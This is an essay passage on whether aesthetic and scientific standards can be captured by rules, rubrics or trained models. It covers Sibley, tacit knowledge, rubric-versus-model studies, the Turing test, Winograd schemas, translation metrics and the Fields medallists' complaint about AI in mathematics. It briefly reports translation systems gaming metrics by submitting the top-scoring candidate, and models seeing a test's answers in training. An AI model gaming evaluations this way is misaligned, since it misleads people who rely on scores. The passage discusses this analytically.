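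The philosophers Ted Cohen and Peter Kivy objected to Sibley's further claim that detecting aesthetic qualities takes a special sensitivity, arguing that anyone can tell a graceful line from an ungraceful one. This is a good objection to that claim, but it doesn't affect premise 3, because people can recognise something easily without having a rule for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some aesthetic words, such as "elegant", seem to have conditions that can be stated in ordinary terms. If so, Sibley's conclusion holds for fewer words than he thought.

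The philosopher Monroe Beardsley proposed that things are aesthetically good because of their unity, intensity and complexity. Even if he was right, we would still need a rule for which brushstrokes make a painting intense. Many rubrics have the same problem. "The rhythm holds when read aloud" may be a good criterion for a story, but the judge still has to decide whether the rhythm holds.

Premise 1 raises another difficulty. If grace depends entirely on a line's ordinary features, an exact copy of a graceful line is graceful too, so a complete description of that line is a sufficient condition for grace. Premise 3 must therefore concern descriptions general enough to cover new cases. But a trained neural network also covers new cases, and it is just a list of numbers, with instructions for combining them, that anyone could print out. If such a network always recognised graceful lines, it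 would provide a general sufficient condition for grace in terms of black and white dots. Sibley could reply that a rule has to be something a person can understand and follow, which the printout isn't.

### Stating, programming and learning

That reply shows that the argument implies little about machines. People who say that taste can't be reduced to rules may mean that nobody can state the standard, that no program can apply it, or that no machine can learn it. Sibley argued only that nobody can state it. He even imagined a person with no taste who, by shrewd observation, works out some generalisations and often says the right thing. Sibley thought this person could never be very confident about the next case and would not be exercising taste, but a scoring program only has to say the right thing often.

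Premise 1 counts against the claim that no program could apply the standard. A grid of 100 by 100 black or white squares allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ drawings, a finite number. If each drawing either is or isn't graceful, and nothing outside the drawing matters, then a table of all the answers exists, and a program could look them up. Nobody could compile this table, so the point has no practical use. Some philosophers also think that a work's aesthetic qualities depend partly on its origin, in which case the table would also have to include each drawing's origin.

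Whether a machine can learn the standard depends on what kind of knowledge the standard is. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. This is tacit knowledge, which people use and share but can't fully put into words. Machines have since learned to recognise faces from examples, so they can learn some knowledge that is tacit for people.

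In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone; they needed contact with people who had built one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins separated knowledge held in the body from knowledge that belongs to a society. Balancing on a bicycle is bodily knowledge, and engineers can write equations for it and build a robot that rides. Riding in city traffic also requires knowing what other road users expect, which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins thinks people acquire this collective tacit knowledge only by taking part in the society that has it.

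### Programs, rubrics and trained models

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., October 2026) reports the largest attempt so far to measure what rules leave out. The researchers gathered 2.8 million texts in seven domains: software, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The texts come with 317 million judgements that people had made for their own purposes, such as votes, prizes and decisions to publish. About 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are totals, such as the number of likes. The researchers turned the judgements into 42 prediction tasks, for example whether a conference accepted a paper or whether readers gave a story many upvotes.

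They compared three ways of predicting the outcome:

- Programs measure things such as whether a change to some code makes a test fail, or how a story's paragraphs are arranged.
- Rubrics add criteria in words, such as "deliberate contrasts of image and tone", which a language-model judge scores. Another model learns how to weigh all the scores.
- A trained model, with 8 billion parameters, reads the texts along with people's verdicts and learns whatever it can from them.

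Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For upvotes on stories, the programs scored 0.609, the rubrics 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The trained model therefore beat guessing by 0.292 and the rubrics by 0.165, so the rubrics captured 57% of what the trained model could predict and missed 43%:

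share missed = (0.792 − 0.665) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 43%

The whole here is what one trained model can predict, and readers may care about much else. Results for all three methods are available for only about two-thirds of the tasks. The following ranges come from applying the same calculation to the published scores, with 0% where the rubrics did at least as well as the trained model:

| Domain | Captured by programs alone | Missed by programs and rubrics |
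|---|---|---|
| Software | 26–100% | 0–28% |
| Mathematics | 40–80% | 5–26% |
| Law and policy | 64–67% | 12–15% |
| Academia | 22–50% | 36–42% |
| Journalism | 29–60% | 5–32% |
| Fiction | 13–78% | 0–73% |
| Humour | 19–77% | 4–32% |

Programs can check proofs and run tests, but the mathematics and software tasks here are to predict which answers people on a mathematics forum accept or vote for, and which contributions a software project adds. Checks of mathematical correctness hardly predicted which answer the questioner would accept, scoring 0.55 at most. Criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" did better, at about 0.65. The gap in mathematics therefore shows that people who ask for an explanation want more than a valid one, and it casts no doubt on proof checkers. The largest gap in software, 28%, is for contributions that maintainers accept or reject, often for reasons that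 no test covers.

Spangher and colleagues list humour with fiction and peer review as domains where rubrics capture "only" 61% to 85%, but they also call it highly articulable and joke that jokes can be explained after all. These remarks are consistent because the range covers the middle results for the three domains, and humour's is the highest, at 85%. Programs alone capture 30% in humour's middle task, so its standards are fairly easy to put into words but hard to turn into programs. The paper's figure of 34% is the programs' share of what the rubrics capture.

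Two of the best criteria for jokes were whether the joke had a surprising reveal and whether people would want to share it. The first explains why a joke works, but the second comes close to asking the judge to predict the votes. Part of humour's high score may therefore come from criteria that amount to asking whether people like a joke, without explaining why they do.

### Other explanations for the gaps

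A rubric might miss something only because nobody thought of the right criterion. The researchers addressed this by running several programs that propose criteria. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the trend suggested a limit of 0.668. They also estimated how much undiscovered criteria could add, using a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If 40% of the latest proposals are new and the latest round raised the score by 0.01, undiscovered criteria should add at most about 0.01 × 0.4/0.6, or 0.007. This assumes the search finds the most useful criteria first. Better prompts raised the rubrics' scores by 0.05 at most, and better judges by 0.03.

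These checks cover only an automated search. The criteria came from a language model or from a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had published for other purposes. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor might write better criteria.

The trained model's scores might also depend on clues unrelated to quality. To test this, the researchers listed up to 70 such clues per task, such as fashionable vocabulary or an answer's position on the page, and removed from the model's score everything these clues could predict. After this correction, the model still beat the rubrics in only three of 13 tasks, and in one of those the difference was within the noise. The researchers call the other ten results uninformative because the correction also removes real quality. For example, a longer story may be better partly because of what the extra length allows. This is a fair defence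 of the method, but the gaps between the model and the rubrics in those ten tasks remain unproven.

Story upvotes passed this test, with a corrected score of 0.737. But a story's posting time and place in the thread predicted its upvotes with a score of 0.829, better than the trained model did from the text. When the researchers compared only stories that appeared at similar points in a thread, the gap shrank by about 30%.

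In another test, a language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without access to readers' votes. A model trained on these descriptions scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the full stories, so the descriptions preserved 77% of the full stories' advantage over the rubrics. In a smaller trial, removing all praise and blame from the descriptions hardly changed the result. Words could therefore describe most of what the rubrics missed, such as a comic twist in the plot. The rubrics did not state which plots readers prefer, and the model had to learn this from the votes.

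The largest gap, 73%, concerns posts that moderators removed from four online communities about books and long stories, and it has a different explanation. Most of this apparent gap came from disagreement between the communities about which stated criteria matter. The rubrics scored 0.606 with one set of weights for all four communities, but between 0.696 and 0.837 when the researchers fitted the same criteria to each community separately. Separate rubrics for subfields did not help in eight other tasks, including story upvotes.

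### The number of judges

Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean the two always rise together, 0 that they are unrelated). Spangher and colleagues consider this consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. For academic papers, the rubrics captured 64% of what the trained model could predict about which papers received special recognition, 61% for acceptance and 58% for how often papers were cited.

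The number of judges is hard to separate from the type of decision. An editor choosing a few winners, a moderator enforcing rules and a crowd voting on stories differ in much more than number. The median gap in score between the trained model and the rubrics was 0.047 for crowds, 0.044 for accept-or-reject decisions, and 0.022 for selections of the best work. Many of the accept-or-reject decisions had a single judge, yet their gap was nearly as large as the crowds'. Another possible explanation is that people who must defend a selection choose for reasons they can state. Most of the variation between tasks remains unexplained.

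A rubric applied to one paper at a time also leaves out what else the field was publishing, which helps predict citations. When the researchers gave the rubric model data on how often similar papers had been cited, the gap for citations shrank by 46%. The gap was about three times as large for papers from 2019 or earlier as for papers from 2022 onwards.

### Explaining a concept to another model

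A companion study, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, asks which concepts one language model can convey to another. It covers about 1,200 concepts in eight domains. The procedure resembles a guessing game:

1. One model receives an instruction, such as to mark jokes that end with a surprise, and labels a set of texts.
2. A second model sees the texts and labels but not the instruction, and writes an instruction that would explain the labels.
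3. The researchers apply both instructions to new texts and measure how closely the labels match.

They repeated this with models of different sizes and extrapolated the trend. Concepts that depend on a small part of the text, such as a surprise ending, already get through. Those that depend on the whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent, may get through with stronger models. The trend levels off too low for a third group of concepts, such as "comic voice", which tend to involve identity and awareness of social groups.

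People showed moderate or good agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled to convey. "Comic voice" may therefore be a meaningful phrase, and the limit is in these models rather than in language. The forecast is also an extrapolation, and a new kind of model could prove it wrong.

Giving the second model examples helped little with the hardest concepts. This is compatible with the larger study, where models learned standards from examples, because training on thousands of verdicts changed those models themselves. The second model instead had to turn a limited number of examples into an instruction, a step Sibley thought impossible for aesthetic words.

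### Scoring creativity

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (August 2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared automatic scores with human ratings. They took 100 human-written stories from an online forum and 100 from five AI models. In all, 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise and originality, without knowing who or what had written them. A language-model judge, Llama 3.3, did the same.

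On the human-written stories, the judge's creativity scores had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the readers' scores. Assuming no ties, the judge and the readers put about 61 or 62 of every 100 pairs of stories in the same order, compared with 50 by guessing. The correlation was highest for elaboration (the amount of detail), at 0.31, and was 0.01 for surprise. A formula designed to measure creativity by how little of a text already appears on the web did no better, with a correlation of 0.07 across all the stories.

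The judge gave every AI-written story the maximum score for creativity. Readers gave these stories an average of 3.27 and the human-written ones 3.16, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The judge's average for the human-written stories was 4.90, which left little room to rank them. This way of scoring may explain part of the low correlation, and comparing stories in pairs might have produced a higher one.

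The human ratings have weaknesses too. Each story received about 2.2 ratings on average, so one reader's taste could shift its score considerably. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read the stories in Italian. A language model had translated the human-written stories, and translation can easily spoil a joke or a surprise. The study used only one model as a judge, and that model was well behind the best models of 2026. The study is good evidence against using that judge to score creativity from 1 to 5, but weaker evidence about what newer models can do.

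### How far experts agree

A machine's agreement with people means little unless we know how much people agree with each other. Spangher and colleagues measured this for 32,765 papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with an average of 3.8 reviews each. They randomly split each paper's reviews in half and compared the average recommendations, which had a rank correlation of 0.54. Reviewers clearly share a standard, but each half's average also reflects a good deal of individual taste or error.

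Predictions of the conference's decision based on half the reviews scored 0.881, while the trained model, which had only the text, scored 0.777. The people who made the decisions had read the reviews, so the comparison favours the reviewers. Still, unpredictable decisions do not fully explain the model's lower score.

Written rules don't guarantee agreement either. Spangher and colleagues cite research by Daniel Ho, one of their co-authors, in which food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Adding rules did not reduce the disagreement, but having inspectors review one another's work did. This fits the idea that people learn to apply a standard partly from each other, even when the standard is written down.

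Critics may sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. Hume allowed that good critics can differ blamelessly because of temperament, age or the customs of their country. He suggested that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. If two groups of readers differ in this way, averaging their ratings produces a standard that neither group holds. Collecting more ratings would reduce random error, but it would not make the groups agree.

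### Leaving judgements to people

Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gaps are tacit knowledge as a person holds it. After ruling out some other explanations, they are left with the part of the trained model's success that their rubrics don't reproduce. They still recommend measuring the gap for each task, relying on rubrics where it is small, and looking for better ways to learn from people where it is large. More speculatively, they suggest leaving some judgements to people, or accepting that AI may never do well at them.

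The advice about rubrics follows from results on 16 tasks in which the researchers could check which item people had chosen from a group, such as the accepted answer to a question. The trained model picked the chosen item more often than the rubrics did in 13 of the tasks. When the two disagreed about which papers other researchers would cite most, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the rubrics, but when they disagreed about story upvotes, it was right only 1.5 times as often.

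The two methods also differed on 7,236 AI-written stories. The rubrics favoured rising action, a clear payoff and dialogue, while the trained model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Nobody asked readers which stories were better, so this comparison shows only that training AI on the rubrics would favour different stories from training it on the trained model's judgements.

The gaps don't support the advice to leave judgements to people, because each gap is a difference between two machines and consists of something that one of them learned. A large gap is therefore a reason to train on people's verdicts instead of relying on a rubric. The advice would need evidence that people judge a task better than the best trained model, and the study wasn't designed to test that.

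The researchers also mention Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch's example of writing a genuine love letter. They argue that no fixed rule can describe how to do this, because people keep changing what counts as sincere. Even if a machine wrote beautiful love letters, the person receiving one would still want to know what the sender feels.

People still have a role where tastes change quickly, because a model that learned those tastes from them will need their new verdicts to keep up. The researchers trained a model on press releases up to 2021 and had it predict which releases from 2022 and 2023 the news media had picked up. It scored 0.066 lower than a model trained on all the years, and lower than the rubrics, though it also had somewhat less training data. A model trained on jokes up to 2018 lost 0.042 on jokes from the next two years. For acceptance of conference papers, the loss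 was 0.011, small enough to be due to chance.

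## Tests of understanding

Whether a model understands the jokes it predicts people will like depends partly on what understanding is. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, describes three common views in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Behaviourists think that understanding something means being able to do the right things. Functionalists also require the right kind of process inside, such as reasoning or planning. A third group requires grounding, a connection between words and what they refer to, for example through sight or touch. Nguyen thinks that disputes about current models often come from these different requirements rather than from disagreement about the evidence. The behaviourist view is the easiest to turn into a machine-checkable criterion, because a program can mark answers.

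### Turing's game

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to decide which is the person. The questions can be about anything. In one exchange Turing imagined, the interrogator asks whether a sonnet could compare someone to a winter's day instead of a summer's day, since the metre would allow it. The witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing noted that examiners already play this game with a single witness in a viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote.

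One can set out the case for the test like this:

1. We can't observe other people's understanding directly, so we infer it from what they say and do.
2. A machine that passes the test gives the same evidence in conversation as a person does.
3. So we have the same reason to credit the machine with understanding.

A common reply is that premise 1 leaves out our background knowledge about other people. We also know that they have brains like ours and learned language much as we did, so their answers probably come from processes like our own. We don't know this about a machine, so the same answers are weaker evidence when a machine gives them.

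Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute Turing tests for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that instruction. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly rephrases what people type, 23% of the time.

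A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the interrogators found the slangy GPT-4.5, at 73%, more convincing than the real people. The instruction changed how the model wrote but presumably not how well it understood English, so the rise from 36% to 73% came mostly from better acting. Turing's threshold is also low. GPT-4.5 met it even without the instruction, when interrogators were right 64% of the time, and ELIZA missed it by only seven points.

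### Block's table of answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect performance would not be enough:

1. In a test of fixed length, an interrogator can type only a finite number of different things.
2. Programmers with unlimited time could therefore write a sensible reply for every point that any such conversation might reach, and store all the replies in a table.
3. A machine that only looked up replies in this table would pass.
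4. Looking up a stored reply is not understanding.
5. So a machine can pass a test of any fixed length without understanding anything.

The table would be too large to build. An interrogator who types 1,000 characters on a 30-key keyboard can produce about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ different texts. Most are gibberish, but even ten sensible choices for each word of a 200-word text would give 10²⁰⁰ texts, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block accepted that the machine was impossible in practice, but his claim was about what understanding is, and a counterexample to a definition can be imaginary.

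The size of the table does matter for real machines. In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber compared Turing's test to an interactive proof, in which a checker becomes convinced by asking unpredictable questions. No real machine could hold a large enough table, so one that reliably gives sensible answers in a long conversation must produce them from something far more compact. This rules out pure lookup, but it doesn't show that a functionalist would accept the compact process as understanding.

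Another reply is that the table contains the understanding of the programmers who wrote it. Block agreed that the intelligence on display was theirs, but this supports his conclusion, because someone talking to the machine would learn about the programmers' understanding, not the machine's. The same thing happens on a small scale when a model has seen a test's published answers during training.

### Searle's Chinese room

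Block's machine fails because of how it works inside. John Searle had argued in 1980 that no program could do better. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to send back, depending only on the shapes of the ones he received. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. The argument that he built on this story has three premises:

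1. A program manipulates symbols according to their form alone.
2. Understanding a language requires knowing what its symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is never enough for knowing what they mean.
4. So running a program is never enough for understanding a language.

The story is meant to support premise 3. The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room. He may understand nothing while the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands it. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the reply say that there would then be two systems in one head, and that asking the English-speaking one proves nothing about the other. The story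 therefore can't establish premise 3 for someone who already doubts it, but the systems reply doesn't show that the room understands Chinese either.

According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding but could gain it from cameras and arms, which would give the symbol for "hamburger" some connection with hamburgers. This is the grounding view. Searle objected that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. But he also conceded that a connection with the world is a fact about the system that the rule book alone doesn't include.

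If either argument succeeds, passing a test doesn't guarantee understanding, but it can still be evidence of it. Suppose half the candidates for an oral examination understand the subject, and the examination passes 90% of those who do and 10% of those who don't. Then 90% of the candidates who pass understand the subject, even though bluffing is possible. Someone who accepts premise 3 has a separate reason to discount a pass by a computer, based on a theory of meaning rather than a defect in the examination. For everyone else, the difficulty is that nobody knows the two pass rates for machines.

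### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that leaves no room for acting and that a program can mark. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, who had used a question of this type in the early 1970s. Each question comes as a pair of sentences that differ in one word or phrase:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
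- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The task is to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy if the last word is "big" and the suitcase if the last word is "small". Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern required questions that people find easy but that can't be answered from word associations. They rejected "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because a program could answer correctly by noticing that "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

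The two sentences of a pair have the same grammar, so a program that relies on grammar alone will give the same answer for both and get one wrong. To get both right, it seemed, a program would have to know that a big object doesn't fit into a small container. Other pairs depended on different facts, about things like permits, gratitude or falling trees, so no short list would be enough.

At a contest in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le reached 63.7% by replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn and using language models to calculate which version was more probable. In 2019 another group had people write about 44,000 similar questions and trained a language model on them. The model scored 90.1% on the original challenge, close to the 92% that people had scored. Davis and Morgenstern later helped to write a history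 of the challenge, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

Other researchers soon found that the score overstated what the models could do. A model that ignores the crucial word gets 50% of the sentences right but none of the pairs, so Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. In *Back to Square One* (2021), they also showed that models could use clues in the rest of the sentence to beat chance on some questions, even when the part a person would need was removed. After correcting for such clues, they found that models without special training on these questions did no better than guessing. They concluded that most of the progress came from training on similar questions. These results apply to the models of that time, and current ones are far more capable.

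Even a perfect score on Levesque's test may tell an examiner much less about a machine than about a person. The test was meant to stand in for a much wider ability. In people it probably does, because someone who can work out why a trophy won't fit will also know many other simple things about sizes. Nguyen describes the abilities of AI models as "jagged" by comparison. Models that can solve research-level mathematics problems have also ranked 9.11 as greater than 9.9.

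### Marking a translation

Translators face Winograd's problem in their ordinary work. The French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine, so "it is too big" becomes *il est trop grand* and "it is too small" becomes *elle est trop petite*. A translator who misunderstands the sentence will choose the wrong pronoun. Good translations are therefore some evidence of understanding, if a program can recognise them.

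For many years, the standard program was BLEU, which researchers at IBM published in 2002. It compares a translation with a human reference by counting the words and short sequences of words they share, and penalises translations that are too short. Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the decision until Friday". The incorrect translation "The committee postponed the decision until Monday" shares six of its seven words with the reference, while the correct translation "The committee put off its decision to Friday" shares only four of its eight. Averaged over thousands of sentences, BLEU scores could still show that one system was much better than another, but they became less useful as systems improved and the remaining errors became subtler.

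Learned metrics, such as COMET, are neural networks trained on human judgements of translations. To test them, researchers ask professional translators to mark each error in a translation and grade how serious it is. A metric is good if its scores agree with the scores calculated from these marks.

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) gave human evaluators the same test as the metrics, ranking both by how well they agreed with other human evaluations. The best metrics often ranked as high as the people or higher. The researchers warned against concluding that metrics now evaluate translations as well as people do. One reason for caution is that a metric can agree with the average translator by learning that translator's habits, including any mistakes.

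The results also depend on what the metric has to judge. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie and colleagues, 2025) reports on that year's international comparison. Large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, but older learned metrics that compare a translation with a human reference did better on individual passages. Ranking systems can be easier because averaging reduces error. If a metric's error on one passage is typically 10 points and the errors are independent, its error on the average of 400 passages is about half a point. Finding the exact words that were wrong and performing consistently across many languages remained difficult.

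Translation systems can also exploit the metrics. Some produce many candidate translations and submit the one that a metric scores highest. The organisers of the 2025 translation contest warned that their preliminary, automatic ranking might favour such systems, and they used human evaluation for the final ranking. A metric whose scores closely match translators' judgements on ordinary output may match them less closely on output chosen for its high score, as Goodhart's law predicts.

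### Understanding a theory

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. Scientists would find it very useful, but they would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues used AI to find more than a dozen new designs for gravitational-wave detectors that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than existing ones. Anyone with the right software can calculate how each design performs, but after half a year of analysis, the researchers still didn't understand why the designs worked.

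Krenn and Champion define what was missing using a criterion that the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose characteristic consequences they can recognise "without performing exact calculations". For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who can only calculate the right pressure from the gas law doesn't meet the criterion.

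The criterion has already been useful in designing software. Krenn's program Theseus represents experiments in quantum optics as graphs and removes every part that a solution doesn't need. When it solved one problem about entangled particles, the researchers immediately saw why the solution worked and extended it to more complicated cases without running the program again.

The criterion is harder to apply to a machine, because everything a computer does is a calculation. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues proposed two conditions, either of which would show that an AI system has gained scientific understanding. The first is that it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert.

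They turned the condition about teaching into a test. A human or machine teacher explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately, in various contexts. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart, the teacher has scientific understanding.

The separate questioning is important because people can learn from things that understand nothing. A physicist can gain understanding from a textbook, or from studying a puzzling computer-generated design for a few weeks, but neither the textbook nor the design could answer the referee's questions. Block's table could answer them in principle, so this test is no more conclusive than Turing's. The test can also fail a teacher who understands the theory but explains it badly. If teacher and student share a misunderstanding, their explanations may be equally poor, so the referee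 must also judge whether the explanations are good.

Krenn and Champion acknowledge that the test can't be used on a large scale, and they ask whether anyone can find a computable approximation. One possible approximation is a set of unfamiliar qualitative questions, such as whether moving a mirror makes a signal stronger or weaker, with the correct answers taken from simulations. A program could mark thousands of these, but it couldn't tell whether the machine had recognised the answer or simulated the experiment, the distinction de Regt and Dieks cared about. A tight limit on computing time would exclude long simulations but not a fast formula.

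### The medallists' statement

Mathematicians also distinguish between having an answer and understanding it. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding" (quoted by Bessis in *The fall of the theorem economy*).

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published a complaint, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). It describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. AI companies now solve such problems to demonstrate their models, often announcing results before anyone has isolated the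 new methods. The medallists fear that mass-produced verdicts of "true" or "false" will damage the process of discussion and simplification that used to follow a solution.

Terence Tao had worked out the reasoning in a lecture that summer. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, lists goals such as solving problems, developing theories and training students, and observes that progress on one used to bring progress on the others. That made any of them a usable proxy for the rest, until AI allowed people to pursue one by itself. He then tries to state what mathematicians want from problem-solving, and extends the goal each time he finds a way to meet it that nobody would be happy with:

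| Goal | How one could meet it and still fail |
|---|---|
| Solve as many problems as possible | Many of the solutions are wrong |
| Also verify the solutions | Nobody understands the proofs |
| Also explain them clearly | Other mathematicians never absorb or use the results |
| Also have the community digest and accept them | The results never become part of the standard theory |

The last version of the goal therefore includes a place in the definitive theory of the field. Of the requirements in this list, only verification has a machine-checkable criterion that mathematicians generally trust. AI can partly provide clear explanation. Tao cites a trial in which experts graded AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition, and seven received at least one passing grade. But he also warns that a proof can be too polished. If every step looks equally easy,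 the text may be hard to learn from, even if it is pleasant to read. Human authors tend to write more carefully, or apologise, where they found the argument hard, which tells readers where to slow down and passes on some of the field's tacit knowledge.

By October Tao was putting the point more strongly. In a lecture at Caltech, he called further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone "actively harmful" to mathematics in the long run, The Indian Express reports. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not destinations. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and an early answer from a machine may stop people from making them. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another of the medallists, compared such answers to airlifting someone to the summit of Everest, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s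 methods*.

### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and learned about sequences of differences long before he met them in class. But he denies that understanding is the goal of all mathematicians. Some want it mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. Gowers thinks both attitudes are legitimate.

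This is a good reply to the claim about what mathematics is for. It doesn't address the claim about proxies, because a mathematician who cares only about solutions can still agree that a solution no longer shows that anyone has understood something.

Nguyen's reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) is more radical. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before and varies between people. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb. On this view, a verified machine proof is one more tool, and there will be so many such proofs that people will have to decide which are worth understanding.

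Nguyen is right that understanding everything was never the standard, but mathematicians who use a theorem they can't prove usually know, or could find, someone who can explain it. For some AI proofs, there may be no such person. Tao notes that a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős contains dozens of AI-generated submissions, and that no expert has volunteered to vouch for many of them.

M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medallists about understanding but criticises them for saying too little about their own institutions. Universities have long counted papers and citations when deciding whom to hire. If the number of theorems is a poor measure of mathematical value, it was already one before AI companies adopted it. This weakens the complaint against the companies, but it is also another reason to find a better measure.

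### Shorter proofs

The length of a formal proof is a poor measure of understanding by itself, although a program can easily count the lines and mathematicians often do understand a theorem better once someone has found a shorter argument. In Lean, the shortest proof of a fact may be one word that starts an automatic search, which explains nothing to a reader. An author can also shorten a proof by moving part of it into a library. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days and still ran to tens of thousands of lines.

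A better version would measure the change in the length of a whole library, much as description length counts a theory together with the data. Suppose a new concept takes 300 lines to define and develop, and then shortens each of 50 other proofs by 20 lines. The library becomes 700 lines shorter. If only ten proofs benefit, it becomes 100 lines longer. A concept can't score well on this measure by shortening a single proof, but the result still depends on which theorems the library contains.

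### Reuse in later work

By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. This left open why some equations of that degree can be solved with roots. Évariste Galois assigned each equation a group of permutations of its solutions and showed that a property of the group determines whether the equation can be solved this way. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas became fundamental throughout mathematics. A proof checker would have accepted both arguments, but counting their later uses would clearly separate them.

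It would also have taken a long time, since Galois died in 1832 and his main work appeared in print only in 1846. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, gives a later example. Kolmogorov and Sinai brought entropy from physics into pure mathematics in the late 1950s, Donald Ornstein used it to settle a major classification problem in 1970, and Lewis Bowen extended it to new cases in 2010. Gangloff suggests that a program could score a proposed concept by how many theorems follow from it. But somebody must propose the concept first, and Gangloff thinks that current AI systems have most trouble with that step.

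In a formal library, a program can count how often each theorem is reused, since each proof records the theorems it depends on. The count will be highest for basic facts such as a + b = b + a, so it measures convenience as well as insight. It also includes uses by people or machines that apply a theorem without understanding its proof. If AI systems write thousands of proofs that cite one another's lemmas, those lemmas may all have high counts without anyone having read them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, mentions a report co-authored by the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska that distinguishes code the kernel accepts from code that people can read, maintain and reuse. Counting only uses by human authors would be closer to what the medallists want, but it requires knowing which proofs people wrote.

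### Success in teaching

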